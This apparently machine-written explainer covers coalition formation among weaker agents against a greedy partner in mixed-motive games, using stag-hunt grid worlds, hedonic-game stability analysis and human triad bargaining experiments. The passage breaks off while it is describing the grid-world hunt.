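# How weaker agents form coalitions against an exploitative partner in mixed-motive environments

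## What counts as a coalition of weaker agents against an exploitative one?

Three hunters share a small patch of ground with a few stags and some hares. It takes two hunters to bring down a stag. One of the three is greedy, and whenever he joins a kill he takes three times as much meat as each partner for the same work. If the other two can reach a stag without him, they can kill it themselves, split it evenly and both eat better.

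Researchers who study artificial agents in shared environments build games like this one to find out whether agents will form alliances that nobody programmed. A coalition, or alliance, is two or more agents who coordinate for their joint benefit. It counts as a coalition of weaker agents against an exploitative one when its members shut out or fight off an agent that gains at their expense. Either hunter can leave the alliance at any moment because nothing outside it holds them to it. Part of game theory deals instead with binding coalitions, which a court or other outside authority enforces.

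The greedy-hunter game comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*. In an appendix, they use the term "alliance of the disadvantaged" for one set of screenshots in which two agents shake off a greedy third, but they don't report how often this happened. This is the only direct evidence for the exact behaviour, and it is thin. Other experiments test parts of this behaviour by looking at whether weaker people ally against a stronger one, whether learning agents can form alliances at all, whether a group can hold off attackers, and whether language models do any of this. Their results can make the alliance more or less believable as a general pattern, but none reproduces it.

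### The hunt as a game

The hunters are in a mixed-motive environment, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They agree about killing the stag but disagree about dividing it. In chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in the card game Hanabi, everyone shares a score, so players of either game know from the start who is a friend and who is an enemy. In a mixed-motive environment, as Huang and colleagues stress, relationships are not settled in advance, and an agent's best action can change with what the others do. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate example, a conquest game modeled on *Risk*. Each of the four players has a secret objective to capture two particular regions of the map. Players whose targets do not overlap make natural allies for a while, but only the first to complete their objective wins.

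The standard mathematical description of such a setting is a Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. In the hunt, the state is the position of every hunter and animal on the grid. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and Huang and colleagues allow six: stay put, move in one of four directions, or hunt. Together these form the joint action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. Each agent then receives its own reward, $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Greed matters because the rewards are separate. If every hunter received the average of the group's takings, they would not care who ate the stag, and nobody would have a reason to leave anyone behind.

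A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "with a hare underfoot and a partner two steps away, wait with probability 0.9". An agent that looks ahead wants a policy with a high expected total reward,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a stag ten steps away is worth about 60 per cent of the same stag now.

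A reinforcement learning agent finds a policy by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earned rewards. It does not always find the good outcome. When Huang and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learner on a map with four hares and one stag, its agents mostly learned to chase hares. Their own algorithm, Hierarchical Opponent modeling and Planning (HOP), also estimates each other agent's goal and searches ahead for the best response.

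Self-play is training in which all the agents use the same learning algorithm. Agents trained this way develop habits. For example, HOP agents that had hunted stags together in training expected strangers to hunt stags too, and had to correct this belief when they met three agents that only hunted hares. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, to mean that one language model plays all seven countries in a variant of the board game *Diplomacy*, with no training in the game.

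In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, a hunter needs a partner to get a large reward but can get a small one alone. In Huang and colleagues' ordinary version, with four hunters and no greedy one, a stag is worth 10 points, split evenly among the two or more who hunt it, and a hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. If the others are hunting the stag, a hunter does best to join them. If they are hunting hares, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so it is better to hunt hares too. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone hunting hares are therefore both stable patterns. Hunting the stag earns more points but is riskier, so the difficulty is trusting the others enough to skip the hare.

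### Why two players are not enough

The four-hunter game grew out of a two-player one. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) includes a grid version in which two agents gain 5 points each if they step onto the stag at the same moment, and an agent that steps onto it alone loses points. If one agent turned greedy, the other could accept the bad split or pick plants, the safe option. With no third agent in the game, it could not replace its greedy partner or join with anyone against it.

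Once there is a third hunter, any two can take the stag, so the greedy one becomes replaceable. A two-player experiment cannot show a coalition against a third party, however well its agents cooperate or retaliate.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about games whose payoffs always sum to zero. Two players in such a game have no reason to cooperate, and each has an optimal strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. With three players, two can both gain at the expense of the third. To study these alliances, Hughes and colleagues fix the behaviour of one player, whom they call "stubborn", and look at the smaller game between the other two. In that game, each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator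 gets $S$. The two players face a social dilemma if mutual cooperation is better for each than mutual defection ($R > P$) and than being the only cooperator ($R > S$), but greed, fear or both give them a reason to defect. Greed means that a player gains by cheating a cooperating partner ($T > R$), and fear means that being the only cooperator is worse than mutual defection ($P > S$).

The two disadvantaged hunters fit this description. If the greedy hunter's behaviour stays fixed, their choice between waiting for each other and grabbing the nearest hare is a dilemma driven by fear. Neither gains by cheating the other, but a hunter who passes up a hare for a partner who never comes ends up with nothing. The alliance against the greedy hunter therefore contains a stag hunt, and it can fail even when both members would be better off in it.

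### Weaker in what sense

"Weaker" can mean at least three things here, and an agent may be weak in one of them and not in the others.

"Weaker" can mean having a smaller share. In Huang and colleagues' study, the two disadvantaged hunters have the same six actions as the greedy one, run the same algorithm, and each contribute as much to a kill. They are weaker only because the researchers set the greedy hunter's share three times as large. The greedy hunter can enforce that share only through the others' need for a partner, which makes it an unusually easy target.

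Weakness can mean having fewer resources. In *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024) designed a game in which each player starts with some popularity and allocates tokens every round, keeping them, giving them to others or using them to attack. Tokens have more effect when a more popular player uses them, so popular players can both help more and hurt more. Weak players may therefore need several allies to match one strong opponent, whereas a hunter in a stag hunt needs only one partner. The Apex Game, which Oliver ran with human players in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, has a stricter requirement. The weak players can compete with one another to become the strong player's partner, or they can unite to exclude the strong player, but only if every one of them joins the alliance.

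In the remaining sense, a weaker agent is less able to predict or influence others. Huang and colleagues tested a version of HOP that could not revise its guesses about the others' goals during an episode. With partners that acted at random, this version scored 0.65 and the full algorithm scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 is roughly the score of an agent with long practice against those partners. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, language-model agents won 22.2 per cent of the time under normal rules and 12.3 per cent when they could not influence others by negotiating, with the same troops and map.

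Poor prediction probably does the most damage to an alliance, because an agent that does not recognise an exploiter has no reason to look for allies against it. The language models in Mukobi and colleagues' experiment had armies and could message each other, but they kept attributing peaceful motives to an exploiter long after it had started invading. The models, which included GPT-4, date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that resources don't help an agent that has misread the situation.

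### How the exploiter gains

An exploiter is any agent that gains at its partners' expense, which covers some quite different conduct.

The greedy hunter does his part of the work but takes too much of the proceeds. Among the experiments with artificial agents, only Huang and colleagues' hunt is built around this kind of exploiter. The Apex Game raises a related question for people, because its strong player is an attractive partner, but the weak players may still do better to exclude him.

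A free-rider shares in a reward without doing any of the work. In the snowdrift game, Huang and colleagues' other environment, agents can free-ride by leaving others to clear six snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points but takes 4 from whoever clears it. An agent that clears one alone nets 2 points, while the other three get 6 each. If no agent clears a drift, none of them gets any points. The defectors in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) are similar. Agents in that study play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, where two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

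An attacker takes what others already have. Skaggs and colleagues pit two programmed thieves against a society of eight other agents. The thieves coordinate their raids and go for the weakest target. The exploiter in *Welfare Diplomacy* plays peacefully until the other countries disarm, seizes their territory, and then disarms to collect points for peace.

Hughes and colleagues' stubborn player is hard to classify. It need not take, shirk or attack; it plays a fixed strategy and profits because the other two players fail to form an alliance. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether an alliance can form, but little about how agents respond to being exploited.

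### What the others can do about it

The weaker agents can exclude the exploiter, mislead it or punish it. Which of these works depends heavily on how the exploiter gains.

Exclusion means keeping an agent out of a joint activity and its reward, without necessarily harming it further. It works against the greedy hunter, because only agents that take part in a kill get any of the stag. It is useless in the snowdrift game, where clearing a drift benefits everyone whether they helped or not. It also does little against an attacker, which can attack others without being included in their activities. In Anastassacos and colleagues' population, exclusion is only partial, because every agent chooses a partner each round and the chosen partner cannot refuse. A defector whom nobody picks misses the extra games that popular agents get, but it can still choose a partner to exploit.

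Misleading the exploiter matters when exclusion is physically difficult. The greedy hunter moves as fast as the other two and can see where they are, so they cannot simply bar him from the stag. In the screenshots, the two agents step back and forth until he guesses their direction wrongly. This may be deception or only look like it. Deception is easier to identify in O'Neill and colleagues' game, where players talk in private and don't have to tell the truth.

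Punishment lowers the exploiter's payoff to change what it does next or to weaken it. Sometimes the punisher loses nothing by doing this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to defect gets 1 point by defecting too and 0 by cooperating. Anastassacos and colleagues found that their agents learned to retaliate in this way while cooperating with cooperators. Punishing an attacker tends to require several agents acting together. Mukobi and colleagues prove that early disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of their game with six or more players, but only because the other players would jointly seize the territory of anyone who cheated.

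In other settings, punishing reduces the punisher's own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) lets agents fine a defector, but the punisher loses as many points as the defector, 0.4 in a four-agent stag hunt and 2.1 in a snowdrift game. Each agent would therefore prefer that another do the punishing, which recreates the free-rider problem. The two hunters who leave the greedy one behind avoid this problem if they reach a stag, because they get his share of the meat, so even purely self-interested agents have a reason to try excluding him.

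## When are weaker agents better off without the greedy one?

How much the two weaker hunters gain by leaving out the greedy one depends on how the hunters divide the meat, how useful he is, and how much the two can rely on each other.

In Huang and colleagues' screenshots, the two disadvantaged hunters are blue and green (B and G) and the greedy one is yellow (Y). When all three hunt together, Y gets 6 points and the others get 2 each. When Y hunts with only one of them, Y gets 7.5 and the partner gets 2.5. Both splits fit a rule in which hunters divide a stag worth 10 in proportion to their weights, with B and G weighted 1 each and Y weighted 3. Under the same rule, B and G get 5 each if they hunt without Y. Huang and colleagues publish the rewards but not the calculations below, which are arithmetic on their figures, not experimental results.

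Hunters leave the map once they have made a kill, so each eats only once per game. Someone who misses the stag can still catch a hare worth 1 point, if there is one within reach. That gives five possible groupings:

| Grouping | B | G | Y | Total | Who would rather break away together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Any pair, or all three |
| B with G, Y alone | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | Nobody |
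| B with Y, G alone | 2.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 11 | B and G |
| G with Y, B alone | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11 | B and G |
| All three together | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | Any pair |

B and G more than double their takings by leaving Y out. The hunters' combined total also rises, from 10 to 11, because two hunters are enough for the stag and the third can catch a hare. The total would be 11 whichever hunter caught the hare, so this gain has nothing to do with greed. If there is no hare to catch, the total is 10 with or without Y, and exclusion only moves meat from Y to B and G.

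For a stag worth $V$ and a greedy hunter with weight $w$, a weak hunter gets

$$\frac{V}{2} \text{ with the other weak hunter}, \quad \frac{V}{w+1} \text{ with Y alone}, \quad \frac{V}{w+2} \text{ with both}.$$

Two hunters who can catch a stag on their own are better off without a third, even if he is fair. When $w = 1$, Y is as fair as the others, but B and G would still rather hunt as a pair, for 5 each, than share with him for 3.33 each. Huang and colleagues show a similar case with four equal hunters and two stags. Three of the hunters start two steps from one stag and could safely take it for 3.33 each. Instead, one of them crosses the map to help the fourth hunter catch the other stag, and all four get 5.

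Greed determines which hunter gets left out. At $w = 1$, any pair is as good as any other. At $w = 1.1$, B gets 4.76 with Y and 5 with G, so B and G do best with each other. Without G, B would accept a much smaller share, because hunting with Y would beat catching a hare until $w$ reached 9, when Y would take nine tenths of the stag. With G available, Y becomes the worse partner for B as soon as it takes more than half.

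### Which grouping is stable?

Game theorists call this a hedonic game, in which each player ranks the groups it could belong to and does not care how everyone else is grouped. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), in which players have preferences over both what they consume and which group they belong to. In the hunt, shares are fixed, so a hunter's group determines how much he eats. B most prefers to hunt with G, then with Y, then with both, then alone. G's ranking is the same, with B in place of G. Y most prefers to hunt with either one of them, then with both, then alone.

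A grouping is core-stable if no set of agents would all prefer to leave it and form their own group. The only core-stable grouping in the table is B and G together, with Y alone. Neither B nor G can do better in any other group, so neither would leave, and Y cannot get more than a hare by himself. In every other grouping, B and G would both gain by leaving to hunt together. When all three hunt together, even Y would prefer to drop one partner, since his share would rise from 6 to 7.5.

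Not every hedonic game has a stable grouping. Suppose A most wants to pair with B, B with C, and C with A. Each player's second choice is to pair with the other player, and each likes either pair better than a threesome or being alone. Whichever pair forms, one of its members can leave with the third player and both will be happier. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, show that a stable grouping can fail to exist even under strong restrictions on preferences, such as when players care only about the size of their group, or when they value a group by adding up how much they like each member. A stable grouping is guaranteed if the game has the "top coalition" property, which means that within any set of players, there is some group whose members all like it best among the groups they could form within that set. Among the three hunters, that group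 is B and G.

The weights give the hunt more structure than this. Write $V(S)$ for what a group $S$ catches and $W(S)$ for the sum of its members' weights. Hunter $i$, with weight $w_i$, then receives

$$w_i \times \frac{V(S)}{W(S)}.$$

A hunter's own weight never changes, so everyone wants to be in the group with the most meat per unit of weight. That ratio is 5 for B with G, 2.5 for Y with either of them, and 2 for all three. Any two hunters therefore rank the groups they could both belong to in the same order. Dimitrov (2005), in *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability*, notes that such a common ranking is also enough for a core-stable grouping to exist. So with any fixed weights and any catches, some grouping will be stable, although it may not leave out the greediest agent.

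With a fourth hunter, D, Y may get a partner again. Suppose D also has a weight of 1 and there are two stags. If B and G take one stag for 5 each, D can get 2.5 by hunting the other with Y, or 1 from a hare. D would rather join B and G for 3.33, but their shares would then fall from 5 to 3.33. D therefore hunts with Y, who still gets 7.5. If there is also a fifth hunter with a weight of 1, and still two stags, the four weak hunters can form two pairs without Y.

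### What if the greedy agent joins anyway?

Core stability does not account for the possibility that Y will not stay away. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, analyse groups of language-model agents as hedonic games and define two other kinds of stability that do. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent wants to switch to another group or go alone, whether or not the new group wants that agent. It is individually stable if no agent can gain by switching without making a member of the new group worse off.

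The alliance of B and G is not Nash-stable, because Y can join their stag hunt and get 6 points instead of 1. It is individually stable, because his arrival would cut each of their shares from 5 points to 2, so they would turn him away if they could. Guo and colleagues point out that Nash stability and core stability need not go together. In the hunt, the alliance of B and G is core-stable, while the only Nash-stable grouping is all three together. A weak hunter who leaves the group of three on his own gets a hare, which is worth less than his 2 points, so he stays, although both weak hunters would gain by leaving at the same time.

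On the grid, anyone can join a stag hunt, so B and G earn 5 points each only if they keep Y away. Suppose there are two stags, all three hunters choose one at the same time, and a hunter who arrives alone gets nothing. If B and G always choose the same stag and Y guesses it half the time, each weak hunter averages 3.5 points, halfway between 5 and 2. That is more than the 2.5 points a weak hunter gets from hunting with only Y. But being unpredictable to Y helps B and G little if they can't predict each other. When they also choose independently and at random, they often pick different stags, and each averages only about 2.4 points.

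Dodging also takes time. At Huang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, 5 points that arrive $k$ steps late are worth $5 \times 0.95^k$ now. A weak hunter who could get 2.5 points with Y immediately should accept a delay of up to 13 steps to get 5. If the immediate alternative is 2 points from a three-way hunt, the hunter should accept a delay of up to 17 steps. Games last 30 steps, so a fairly long chase is worthwhile for B and G if they expect to escape Y eventually.

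### When does exclusion stop paying?

So far Y has contributed nothing that B and G could not do themselves. Suppose instead that he is a better hunter, and any group that includes him brings in a stag worth $V'$. B then prefers hunting with Y to hunting with G when

$$\frac{V'}{w+1} > \frac{V}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad V' > \frac{V(w+1)}{2}.$$

With the published figures, this threshold is 20, so Y has to double the stag's value before B would choose him over G. The threshold rises with Y's greed, and an agent with a weight of 5 would have to triple the stag's value.

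When Y's help makes the stag worth between 20 and 25, B and G face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by abandoning the other but both lose if they both do it. If the stag is worth 22, for example, B gets 5 by staying with G, but 5.5 if he joins Y while G waits for him. G is then left with a hare at best. If both join Y, all three share the stag and the weak hunters get 4.4 each, which is less than the 5 they would have had together. In the original hunt, B had no reason to abandon G and only had to worry about whether G would turn up. Above 25, a weak hunter gets more than 5 even when all three hunt together, so he no longer has a reason to keep Y out.

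An agent with a useful skill is not always worth including. Guo and colleagues give an example in which agents split the proceeds equally, so nobody is greedy, but coordination costs rise with group size. Two agents produce a total value of 0.21, or about 0.10 each. Adding a third agent, who has the highest score on one of three skills, raises coordination costs so much that the total drops to 0.07, or about 0.02 each. The original two would do better without the third, as B and G would, although for a different reason.

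Reliability can also tip the balance. Suppose that B has to commit to one partner, that G will turn up with probability $p$, and that Y will turn up with probability $q$. If B gets nothing when his partner fails to appear, he should choose G when

$$p\,\frac{V}{2} > q\,\frac{V}{w+1}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2q}{w+1}.$$

At $w = 3$, this means $p > q/2$. G offers twice the payoff that Y does, so he is the better choice if he is more than half as reliable as Y. For example, if Y is certain to turn up, G must turn up more than half the time.

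This leaves out the hare. If B can still catch one after his partner fails to appear, the condition loosens to $p > 3q/8$, because he loses less from a failed meeting. If waiting means losing the hare, he must also compare waiting for each partner with the guaranteed point from the hare. He should then wait for G only if $p$ is above 0.2, and for Y only if $q$ is above 0.4. An agent that is unsure about both partners may reasonably go for the hare, even though the alliance would earn the most points if it worked.

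### What if the shares are negotiable?

In Huang and colleagues' hunt, the environment fixes Y's weight at 3, so he cannot offer anyone a better deal, even when taking less would save him from exclusion. If the hunters could negotiate the division, B and G's alliance would no longer be stable.

Suppose that any group of two or more can kill the stag and divide the 10 points however its members like. Let $x_B$, $x_G$ and $x_Y$ be what the hunters end up with. No pair would leave if

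$$x_B + x_G \geq 10, \quad x_B + x_Y \geq 10, \quad x_G + x_Y \geq 10.$$

Adding these gives $2(x_B + x_G + x_Y) \geq 30$, so the hunters would need at least 15 points between them. They have only 10, or 11 if one of them catches a hare and shares it. No division satisfies all three pairs, so the core, the set of divisions that no group would leave, is empty.

If B and G have agreed to an even split, Y can offer B 6 points and keep 4. B gains 1 point, Y gains 3 compared with his hare, and G loses his partner. But G can then offer Y an even split. Y moves from 4 points to 5, G moves from 1 to 5, and B is left with the hare. B can now make an offer to either of them, and so on, because whichever two agents pair up, the third can offer one of them a better deal and still get more than a hare.

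To break up the alliance, though, Y has to stop being greedy. B already gets 5 with G, so Y must offer B more than half of the stag. Y could do this without free bargaining if he could publicly cut his weight from 3 to 0.9. B would then get 5.26 by hunting with Y, and Y would keep 4.74, far more than a hare. Fixed shares protect the weak alliance by preventing Y from making this concession.

Dimitrov and Haake (2006), in *A note on the paradox of smaller coalitions*, study the general case of moving from negotiable to fixed shares. They start with a game in which some groups can win and others cannot, apply a rule for dividing the winnings, and treat the result as a hedonic game. One sufficient condition for stability is the absence of the "paradox of smaller coalitions", which arises, roughly, when a winning group loses members and someone who stays ends up with less. This never happens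 under the hunt's fixed weights, because removing anyone from the group of three raises the shares of the other two. A stable group of hunters can therefore exist once a rule fixes the shares, even if open bargaining over the same stag has no stable division.

The core depends only on whether a group could gain by leaving. When agents cannot make binding agreements, the group that leaves may also break up. The usual concept when players can talk freely but cannot commit themselves is coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. A deal is stable in this sense if no group can gain by a joint change of plan that would itself hold, meaning that no smaller group within it would want to change plans again.

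If shares are fixed and a group can refuse unwanted members, B and G's alliance passes this test because each already gets as much as he can in any group. An agreement to hunt as three fails, because B and G would both gain by leaving and neither would then want to abandon the other. If shares are negotiable, B and G's alliance fails too, because once B has accepted Y's offer of 6 points, neither B nor Y can do better by breaking the new deal on his own. Whatever division the hunters start from, some pair can make a similar deal, so no division is coalition-proof.

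B might still be wise to refuse. The test covers only whether the agents who changed their plan would change it again, not any offer G might make afterwards. If G has time to win Y over, B will have given up a safe 5 points for a hare. Y's offer is much more tempting if Y and B are already next to the stag and can finish the hunt before G replies.

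## Do weaker people ally against a stronger one?

When three people of unequal strength bargain and any two of them can win, the two weaker ones usually ally and leave out the strongest. Psychologists call this the "strength is weakness" effect. Strength here mostly means resources, such as votes or land, and the strongest player can be left out without having done anything greedy. People are more predictable than the theory suggests, in which open bargaining leaves the three hunters without a stable alliance.

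### Why choose a weak partner?

In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), the sociologist Theodore Caplow assumed that the stronger members of a group of three try to dominate the weaker ones. He sorted such groups by their members' relative strength and predicted which alliances would form in each. If one member is stronger than the other two combined, those two gain nothing by uniting, so no alliance forms. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker members together outweigh the strongest and should ally against him. If they are 2, 2 and 1, the weakest should ally with one of the stronger two.

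When three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, Caplow's theory implies that the weakest could ally with either of the others, because he would be the junior partner in both alliances. In *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961), William Gamson narrowed the prediction to one alliance by assuming that people expect shares in proportion to the resources they bring, a rule that also fits the greedy hunter's share. If the prize is 100, the weakest player can expect 40 with the middle player but only 33 with the strongest. The middle player can expect 60 with the weakest but only 43 with the strongest, so the two prefer each other. Under Gamson's assumption, a player gets the largest share by choosing the weakest partner who brings enough to win, because that partner expects the least in return.

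The political scientist William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), holds that players form alliances only as large as they think they need to win. Suppose the three main parties in a parliament of 100 have 40, 26 and 25 seats. The two smaller ones can govern together with 51 seats and keep the largest party out. Riker's formal result assumes perfect information, but a party leader who doubts that all 51 members will turn up to vote has good reason to want a bigger majority.

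### Did the players misunderstand the game?

Vinacke and Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957), using a simplified version of the board game pachisi. Each player had a weight, and every throw of the die moved a player's counter by the number thrown times that weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the strong player always won if everyone played alone. But any two players could beat the third by agreeing on how to divide the prize and combining their weights. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) report in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* that, in this version of the game, the strong player was in 28.9 per cent of the alliances and the two weak players were in 86.5 and 85.4 per cent. About seven in ten alliances must therefore have been between the two weak players.

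The extra weight gave the strong player no advantage once alliances were possible, since any pair could win. Kelley and Arrowood, in *Coalitions in the Triad: Critique and Experiment* (1960), argued that players may not have realised this. Vinacke and Arkoff's groups also played rounds in which the two weak players could not beat the strong one even together. A strong player who had been powerful in those rounds might still feel powerful in the others, and be slow to look for an ally.

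Wissink and colleagues recount that the effect persisted even when experimenters told players that having more resources gave them no more bargaining power. It also appears in games where the strong player cannot win alone and so has no obvious reason to feel safe. Practice may matter more than instruction. In one version with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the alliances people formed changed considerably over 10 to 70 rounds. There is also some evidence that the effect shrinks with experience, so Kelley and Arrowood may have been partly right.

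### What did a modern replication find?

Most of the early experiments were small, and many used imaginary prizes. Wissink and colleagues ran a larger test with real money. In it, three landowners hold 4, 3 and 2 acres, and a developer will pay €100,000 for any 5 acres or more. Any two owners can therefore sell together for the same price, but none can sell alone. Each owner simultaneously makes an offer to one other owner. They then see all the offers, and each selects one. If two owners select the same offer, they have a deal. If not, they start again.

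| Alliance | Shares in proportion to acres | Laboratory groups (52) | Average shares | Online groups (80) | Average shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 acres | 60 / 40 | 35 | 57 / 43 | 52 | 55 / 45 |
| 4 and 2 acres | 67 / 33 | 15 | 54 / 46 | 22 | 55 / 45 |
| 4 and 3 acres | 57 / 43 | 2 | 55 / 45 | 6 | 52 / 48 |

The two smaller owners allied in about two thirds of the groups, both in the laboratory and online. The result also held among players who answered every question about the rules correctly.

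The weaker owners often turned to each other before the strongest owner had asked for anything. In the laboratory, 56 of the 61 middle owners sent their first offer to the weakest owner, and 55 of the 61 weakest owners sent theirs to the middle one. Tilburg University (2021), where Wissink did this research, summarised his thesis as showing that the weak exclude the strong because the strong are greedy. That somewhat overstates the greed of the strongest owners, who claimed €60,000 on average in their first offers in the laboratory, compared with €57,000 for the middle owners. The gap was wider online, at €62,000 compared with €55,000. In both settings, the weaker owners were mostly reacting to what they expected the strongest to demand.

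A third experiment measured those expectations directly. In it, 320 people imagined negotiating for either a party with 3 seats or one of two parties with 2 seats each. The 160 who represented small parties expected the large party to open by claiming 62 per cent of the budget and the other small party to open by claiming 53 per cent. Still, only 97 of them said they would approach the other small party first, a much milder preference than in the land game. The participants did not go on to bargain.

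The strongest owner joined alliances more often when his first offer was more generous than the middle owner's. Across the laboratory and online groups, he joined an alliance in 20 of the 32 groups where his offer was more generous, 8 of the 28 where the two offers were equal, and 17 of the 72 where his was less generous. The strongest owners who allied with the weakest kept about 54 or 55 per cent, far less than the two thirds that Gamson's rule would give them. The weakest owners in those deals did slightly better than those who allied with the middle owner. Avoiding the strongest owner was therefore a sensible response to what he might demand, but not always the most profitable choice.

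### When does strength help?

Land beyond the fifth acre was worthless in this game, so the largest owner brought nothing that the others needed. In *Strength‐is‐weakness* (2023), Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues reported three further experiments with 915 groups of three. They concluded that the effect depends on whether a player's resources give him a legitimate claim to a place in the alliance.

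People can even prefer to ally with a stronger player. *The use of achieved power in a probabilistic mixed-motive coalition situation* describes a contest in which allies added their scores together and competed against the third player for a chance at a $50 raffle prize. The participants tended to want strong partners. This makes sense if a stronger partner improves the odds of winning, just as a greedy partner is worth having if they contribute enough to make up for what they take.

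### What if the weak cannot manage without the strong?

Two weaker players have less choice if they need the stronger one. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, study a three-player stag hunt where they do. Each player can take a safe 60 points or join the hunt, and the hunters divide the catch according to status. With equal status, each hunter gets 110 points if all three join, but only 50 if two do. After each hunt, players can spend points to raise their status for the next one.

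In one version of the game, a player's next status depends only on how much he has just spent compared with the others. In the other, current status multiplies spending, so high-status players can keep their status more easily. Suppose two players with 60 and 40 per cent of the status each spend 10 points. They end up with equal status in the first version and stay at 60 and 40 in the second.

The first version of the model allows either full cooperation or none, but the second allows only none. In the second version, small differences in status grow because whoever has more status takes more of the catch and can put more into the next contest. Eventually the hunt is no longer worthwhile for the player with the least status. Joining uses 20.4 points and a full catch is worth about 214, so a player with less than about a tenth of the total status does better to stay out (calculated from the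 published figures). The other two then have to stop as well, because together they would produce only about 20 points, less than even one hunter uses to join.

Rosokha and colleagues tested both versions on 288 people, some deciding alone and some in teams of two. Each game lasted eight hunts on average. Among people deciding alone, letting status build on itself lowered the cooperation rate by about 22 percentage points, and cooperation fell towards zero as the game went on. Accumulating status was not the only cause, because cooperation also fell in the other version. By their tenth game, 87 per cent of the people deciding alone joined the first hunt, but they cooperated only 48 per cent of the time over the whole game. Cooperation was much easier to lose than to rebuild. Across the experiment, players who had all hunted together did so again 81 per cent of the time, while players who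 had all stayed out stayed out again 97 per cent of the time.

No two disadvantaged players in this game could form an alliance. A player who disliked his share could only stop hunting, which ruined the hunt for everyone. A follow-up, *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), found that limits on spending in the contest increased cooperation, and that most participants agreed on low limits when they could set them.

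Two players who can remove a third by force may ally even if neither trusts the other for long. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, model an authoritarian government in which three agents share the spoils according to their power. Two of them may attack the third together although both foresee turning on each other once they win. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to infer too much loyalty from an alliance.

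### Does it matter whether the strong player chose his share?

In *Impact of Leader Responsibility for Inequity on Subordinate Revolts* (1978), Edward Lawler and Martha Thompson tested whether subordinates would ally against a leader who took an unfair share. They put people in groups of three, each with a leader who had supposedly earned the position by doing well on a sham ability test. On the experimenters' instructions, the leader kept more than half of the group's earnings and gave the other two less than a quarter each. Some subordinates heard that the leader had chosen this division himself, and others heard that he had not. When the leader appeared responsible, 58 per cent of the subordinates joined forces against him, compared with 25 per cent when he did not.

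The leader took an outsized share in both conditions, so the difference must come from something other than the pay. Subordinates may have wanted to punish a leader who chose to be unfair, or they may have expected him to be unfair again.

The threat of revolt can also make powerful people more generous. In *Lords and Vassals*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2020) ran a laboratory competition for power in which lords gave away an average of 28.4 per cent of their eggs, the game's form of wealth. Akerlof, Li and Yeo suggest that the lords may have shared because voters were inclined to topple them, especially stingy lords.

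### What carries over to artificial agents?

The greedy hunter's partners face a simpler decision than the landowners. A weak landowner has to guess what the strongest one will demand, and can guess wrong. In Huang and colleagues' hunt, the rules fix the greedy agent's share, so a weak hunter can prefer the other weak hunter without misjudging who is powerful or holding any belief about fair shares. Kelley and Arrowood's objection therefore doesn't apply to this preference, although a learning agent still has to discover the payoffs from experience.

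Resentment may have driven some of Lawler and Thompson's subordinates, but it need not drive other agents. An agent that only maximises its own reward would treat the two kinds of leader alike, unless it took the leader's choice as a sign of how he would divide the earnings next time.

The human experiments are least informative about how the two weak agents would team up. The landowners could name a partner and propose a split, and they had a deal as soon as two of them selected the same offer. The strongest owner could outbid the weaker two but could not take a share of their sale. On the grid, the weak hunters can't send messages or make contracts, and they have to reach the same stag before the greedy hunter does.

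## How did two agents exclude a greedy third in a grid-world hunt?

In the "alliance of the disadvantaged", two hunters get past a greedy third and head for a stag while the third is moving the wrong way. This takes about six moves. All three hunters run the same algorithm, and Huang and colleagues did not program any of them to cooperate.

### Why the weak hunters had to outrun him

The game is the Markov Stag-Hunt, which places hunters, stags and hares on a grid. It normally has four hunters, although Huang and colleagues mention only three in their account of the alliance. All the hunters act at once and can move one square per step. They can't communicate or look inside each other's neural networks.

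To kill a stag, at least two hunters must be on its square and choose "hunt" on the same step. Hunters leave the grid after any kill, so one who catches a hare can no longer help kill a stag.

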